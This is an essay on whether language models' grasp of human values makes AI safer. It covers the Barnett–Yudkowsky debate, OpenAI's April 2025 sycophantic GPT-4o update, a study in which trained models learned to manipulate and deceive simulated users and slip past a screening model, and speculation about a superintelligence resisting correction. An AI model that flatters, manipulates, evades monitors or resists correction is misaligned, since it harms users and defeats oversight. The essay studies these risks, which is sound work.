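If you ask a current language model whether an exhausted new father would be better off without his baby, it will almost certainly answer no. It can also discuss the electrodes, the experience machine and the cheerful slaveholder about as sensibly as most people. Unlike the programmers in the older scenarios, developers now have systems that understand happiness fairly well before anyone has built a superintelligence. People disagree about how much safer this makes the instruction.

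### A function that engineers can consult

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), less pessimistic. His argument concerns a problem MIRI called value identification. To solve it, engineers need a function that takes any outcome and returns its value about as accurately as an ordinary person would judge it. Barnett stresses that he is not making the broader claim that the three expected a powerful AI to misunderstand human values.

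A machine could understand what people value without giving its makers a function that calculates the value of an outcome, since the machine might lie about what it knows or stay silent. If engineers had the function, they could use it whenever they liked. In principle, they could also connect it to a separate program that searches for good plans.

In Yudkowsky's illustration of the difficulty, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to be further from its centre. You didn't say you wanted her alive and unhurt, so the genie throws her out of the building. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett observes that GPT-4, unlike the genie and the broom, generally does what a user intends and not just what she typed, and that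 it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Bostrom's programmer had no term for happiness in her programming language. Today she could describe the dopamine drip and a scheme for cheaper childcare to a language model, ask it to score each for happiness, and use the scores instead of a definition. Barnett expects later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

Barnett accepts that this would not make any machine care about the scores. Engineers have to specify what people want and also get a machine to pursue it. He thinks MIRI used to describe both tasks as hard, and he quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett takes GPT-4 as evidence that specifying what people want is easier than MIRI expected.

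Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science, and that the surprise changed some of their views. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If that had been right, a system that could discuss happiness would have arrived only shortly before one that could control Earth's destiny, leaving little time to use it.

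Rare errors in Barnett's function matter more for a superintelligence than for a person. Suppose a model scores 999,999 out of a million plans correctly, with the best of them getting a 9, but gives one dreadful plan a 10. Someone who asks about 100 plans chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the dreadful one. A machine that searches all million plans for the highest score will choose it every time, which is another case of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

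Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human accuracy, and says Yudkowsky's own essay asked only for the judgments already in a person's brain. He seems right about the essay. But human accuracy may not be enough for a maximiser, because an ordinary person's judgments would probably also fail if a machine searched a million plans for the one that person most overrated.

### Prediction and preference

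Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the important distinction is between what a system predicts and what it prefers. He argued that because human wishes are complicated, engineers have to give the machine complicated preferences, which makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but were never the main obstacle.

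MIRI had made a similar point with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to disapprove of contraceptives.

Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. They agree that a superintelligence would understand human values and that getting it to care about them is a further problem, which Barnett accepts his function would not solve. Yudkowsky concedes that MIRI did not foresee GPT-4 and so did not word its older explanations with such a system in mind. They still disagree about whether MIRI once saw getting such a function as a major difficulty, and about how much having one now helps.

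One of MIRI's defenders compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers. Both are easy to program, and neither seems to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Critics replied that a stranger would know too little about each decision and think too slowly to advise on thousands of them, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and use all of the machine's information. The critics are right that the comparison underrates language models, but even excellent advice from a built-in model is useful only if the machine acts on it.

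Another commenter gave a reason why better understanding might not help training to produce the right goal. The argument assumes that training tends to settle on the simplest goal that scores well. As a system learns more about the world, a good goal becomes simpler for it to represent, but so do bad ones. Suppose a system needs 30 bits of information to pick out "what makes people happy" from everything it knows, and 20 bits to pick out "what makes people say they approve". If each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the odds in favour of approval are:

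2^(30 − 20) = 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1

A system with more knowledge might need only 15 bits to represent happiness and 5 to represent approval. Both goals would then be easier to represent, but the odds would still be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of approval. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Developers could also include many training cases in which what people approve of differs from what makes them happy, so that a system pursuing approval would score badly. This would work only for cases the developers could recognise.

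The optimists reasonably asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none. If no behaviour could count as evidence that a system cares, the claim that it doesn't care is empty. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter, gave the pessimists a more testable position. He said that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is to make powerful systems care robustly. Such a system would have no competing goals, would generalise correctly rather than just seek approval, and would keep doing so when it searched much harder for ways to get what it wanted. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.

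One pessimist said that a superintelligence should have goals such as having little impact or optimising only mildly, and that a language model would not learn these from human writing because they are not human values. Someone replied that people write about these ideas too, so models learn what they mean. The reply is convincing about what models can learn. It is relevant to an instruction that asks only for an increase in happiness, because a language model can explain what a modest increase would be. It is still uncertain whether developers can train a far more capable system to pursue no more than that.

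The same pessimist granted that language models were a small reason for hope, because human sentences might become central to how an AI thinks. One optimist likewise suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. A machine that wrote "they will object, so I should not tell them about the electrodes" would give its makers some warning, provided that its written reasoning actually guided its actions.

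### What Bostrom's passage claimed

In November 2025, two writers on AI, John David Pressman and Oliver Habryka, argued about the passage in which Bostrom says that an AI may understand that nobody wanted a bliss loop and make one anyway. Pressman had cited the passage when he wrote that Bostrom was wrong because AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before they are superintelligent. Habryka objected that Bostrom plainly allows for this understanding in the passage, so it could not show that he had denied it.

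Pressman answered that he was talking about when the understanding arrives. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Bostrom's programmers give the machine a definition of happiness, and the definition is wrong.
2. The machine becomes superintelligent and acquires a correct idea of happiness.
3. By then it resists changes to its goal, so the programmers cannot replace their definition with its better idea.
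4. If they had possessed a correct idea in a usable form at the start, they would have used it.
5. Bostrom must therefore have assumed that no such idea would be available until it was too late.

Language models, Pressman said, show that this assumption is false. They acquire a detailed idea of happiness early, while developers can still change them.

The argument explains well why Bostrom worried about defining happiness in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Its weak point is the claim that the programmers would have used a correct idea of happiness if they had one. Another participant pointed out that people already had a good idea of happiness in their own brains and could not program it. Similarly, a system might contain the right idea in a form that nobody knows how to extract and make into a goal. The same participant said that early understanding does not contradict Bostrom.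 Contradicting him would require evidence that training a system that already understands human values makes it care about them.

Pressman conceded that a superintelligence with a badly written goal would understand its makers and still pursue the goal. He also accepted that his original sentence had left too much out, and said he does not expect AIs to turn out well by default. He thinks developers would definitely get bad results if they simply trained a system to score well with a language model as the judge. But he also thinks the problem, which nobody used to know how to approach even in principle, is now "merely tricky". Habryka eventually conceded that he could follow the argument and that it seemed to make sense, but he took no position on whether it fitted Bostrom's book.

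Developers can use a model's understanding to shape its behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a method Laukkonen and colleagues describe, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and developers train it on the results. They could include a principle about users' lasting happiness, which the model would apply using what it knows about happiness. But Laukkonen and colleagues share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a model may learn a goal that merely accompanied the intended one during training. Approval is an obvious candidate, and developers have already trained systems to seek it.

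### The update to GPT-4o

A user's thumbs-up, much like the smile in Hibbard's first proposal, is a sign that somebody is pleased, and training makes a system more likely to do whatever produced it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave thumbs-up ratings more influence over GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed in unusual detail.

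OpenAI first trains a model on text and on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals therefore set the goal of training, as a written definition sets the system's goal in Bostrom's example.

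The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a user describes a reckless plan to leave his job. The main signal scores an honest answer at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users' ratings score the honest answer at 5 and the flattering one at 9.

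| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

At a weight of 0.2, the ratings have some influence, but the honest answer still scores higher overall. Once their weight passes one third, training begins to favour flattery, although nobody asked for it and the main signal still rewards honesty more.

According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o not only flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. A user furious with her sister might have felt understood for an evening and ended up in a worse quarrel. In terms of the components of happiness, the update favoured users' enjoyment of the conversation over its effects on the rest of their lives.

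OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly missed this. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy, the technical word for this kind of flattery. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because users liked it, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

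OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The episode is fairly good evidence that understanding doesn't correct a faulty reward. GPT-4o could presumably have explained why flattering an angry person may harm her, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but training still produced the wrong behaviour. The episode is weaker evidence that a machine would know what people want and deliberately pursue something else. OpenAI had rewarded pleasing answers and the model learned to give them, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had a plan.

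OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI says it will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This would be an improvement, because a man who leaves his job on a chatbot's encouragement may give it a thumbs-up that night and feel very differently a year later.

Long-term satisfaction is still only one component of happiness, and a system could raise it by encouraging people to depend contentedly on the system for decades. It is also harder to train on than a thumbs-up, which applies to a single answer. When the man has regrets after a year and several hundred conversations, developers can't tell which answer caused them. Developers may therefore keep relying on quick signals even if they know slow ones are better.

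### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get more positive feedback from users. Training a chatbot to manipulate real people to see how far it will go would be unethical, so other language models played the users. These simulated users asked for help with things such as bookings or personal problems and gave feedback on the answers.

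The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this improved their ratings. When only a small minority of users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would probably conclude it was safe.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with further safety training and with another language model that screened out bad answers. This helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The trained models learned behaviour that the screening model did not catch. This failure matters for Barnett's proposal because the screening model was supposed to supply the judgment about good and bad behaviour that approval lacks.

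The researchers chose which simulated users would reward manipulation, so the experiments don't measure how often real users would. But they show that a model first trained on ordinary human writing, with all the values Heylighen finds in it, can still learn to exploit people if their feedback rewards it. Heylighen's argument that language models acquire intelligence and values together may be right about their initial training, but further training can separate the two.

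### People who use flattering assistants

A flattering assistant may not make people's lives better, even if they like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery on people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those whose assistant took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

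According to Ruan and colleagues, a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact, yet were more likely to go back to the chatbot.

A chatbot that always agrees may change what people expect from their friends. A friend may disagree, talk about her own troubles or need a lift to the airport. Ruan and colleagues cite research in which disagreement was associated with growth in a relationship when both people worked on the problem together. If so, some of what makes a friend less pleasant than a chatbot on a given evening may also make the friendship worth having. Changed expectations could plausibly explain why people become less satisfied with their friends, but the drop in satisfaction alone doesn't establish the cause.

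Three weeks is also a short time in a friendship, and a fall in satisfaction is not the same as losing a friend. There is little research of this kind. Ruan and colleagues point out that an earlier randomised trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as by text or by voice, but had no group that went without one. Ibrahim and colleagues did include people who used no AI, but they mainly compare neutral and sycophantic chatbots. That comparison shows the effect of flattery, but not whether people are better or worse off for using chatbots at all, since a neutral one might do them good.

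These experiments show on a small scale what would worry a eudaimonist about the instruction. Even with present systems, people can prefer an assistant that leaves their relationships worse, so a machine that learned from their ratings would learn to behave more like that assistant. The harm is mild because a chatbot can only offer words, and its users can close the window and call somebody. A superintelligence with the same aim would have many more ways to please them.

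Commercial pressure may push in the same direction. Companies earn more when people keep using their products, particularly if they sell advertising. Ruan and colleagues expect them to keep building overly agreeable chatbots as long as agreement keeps users talking. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work for these companies, count "engagement hacking" and the loss of human autonomy among existing alignment failures. Companies can evidently resist this pressure, since OpenAI withdrew a model that users seemed to like.

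### Whether people could correct the fault

Critics of the catastrophe view can fairly point out that OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o within days, restored the earlier version and published what it had learned. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the numerical test results were good. Developers have corrected other faults too. Laukkonen and colleagues report that early language models refused almost no harmful requests, while more recent ones refused over 97 per cent.

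On this view, a superintelligence will have many predecessors, each with faults that developers can find and fix, and the methods that work on them will also work on the superintelligence.

But OpenAI could correct GPT-4o only because people could see the fault, the company still had the old version, the harm was mostly reversible, and the model did nothing to stop its replacement. With a superintelligence, all four conditions might be absent.

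Users' ratings had favored GPT-4o's flattery, and the fault came to light because some people disliked it or saw what it was doing to others. If a superintelligence made everybody pleased with it, perhaps by changing what they wanted, nobody would make the kind of complaint that alerted OpenAI. Its makers would need evidence that did not depend on anyone's approval, and they would have to trust that evidence over the approval of billions of contented people.

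Restoring old software would not restore a forest or someone's former desires. Even now, people can become so attached to a chatbot that changing it hurts them. Researchers cited by Ruan and colleagues compare this to losing a loved one for heavily dependent users. One woman's ChatGPT companion lost its memory of her about every 30,000 words, roughly once a week, and each time she cried with friends as if after a breakup. If a machine had arranged people's whole lives around itself, removing it might do great harm, and they might vote to keep it.

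GPT-4o also had no way to resist correction, but a superintelligence might resist it to protect its goal. Even the kind of machine Russell proposes might stop deferring to people if training on approval had made it confident that approval was all they wanted.

Repeated correction also leaves some faults to discover after release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose each update to a system has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that tests miss, and that the chances are independent. Over twenty updates, the probability of at least one such fault is:

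1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

A 64 per cent chance of a fault in a chatbot might mean a few bad days and then a better test, but the first serious fault might be permanent in a machine that could prevent its own replacement. Developers of such a machine would need methods that worked before release. Laukkonen and colleagues complain that the present approach deals with problems one at a time, sometimes only after they have caused harm.

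The optimists need to show either that developers can correct a superintelligence's predecessors well enough that it doesn't have the fault, or that it will go on accepting correction. They don't need to show that people could correct it after it had taken control. Evidence from chatbots can support their case only if the faults that matter show up while the systems are still weak. Flattery did show up, since a chatbot needs only words to flatter people, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a preference for implanting electrodes might not show up in a system that has no means of doing so.
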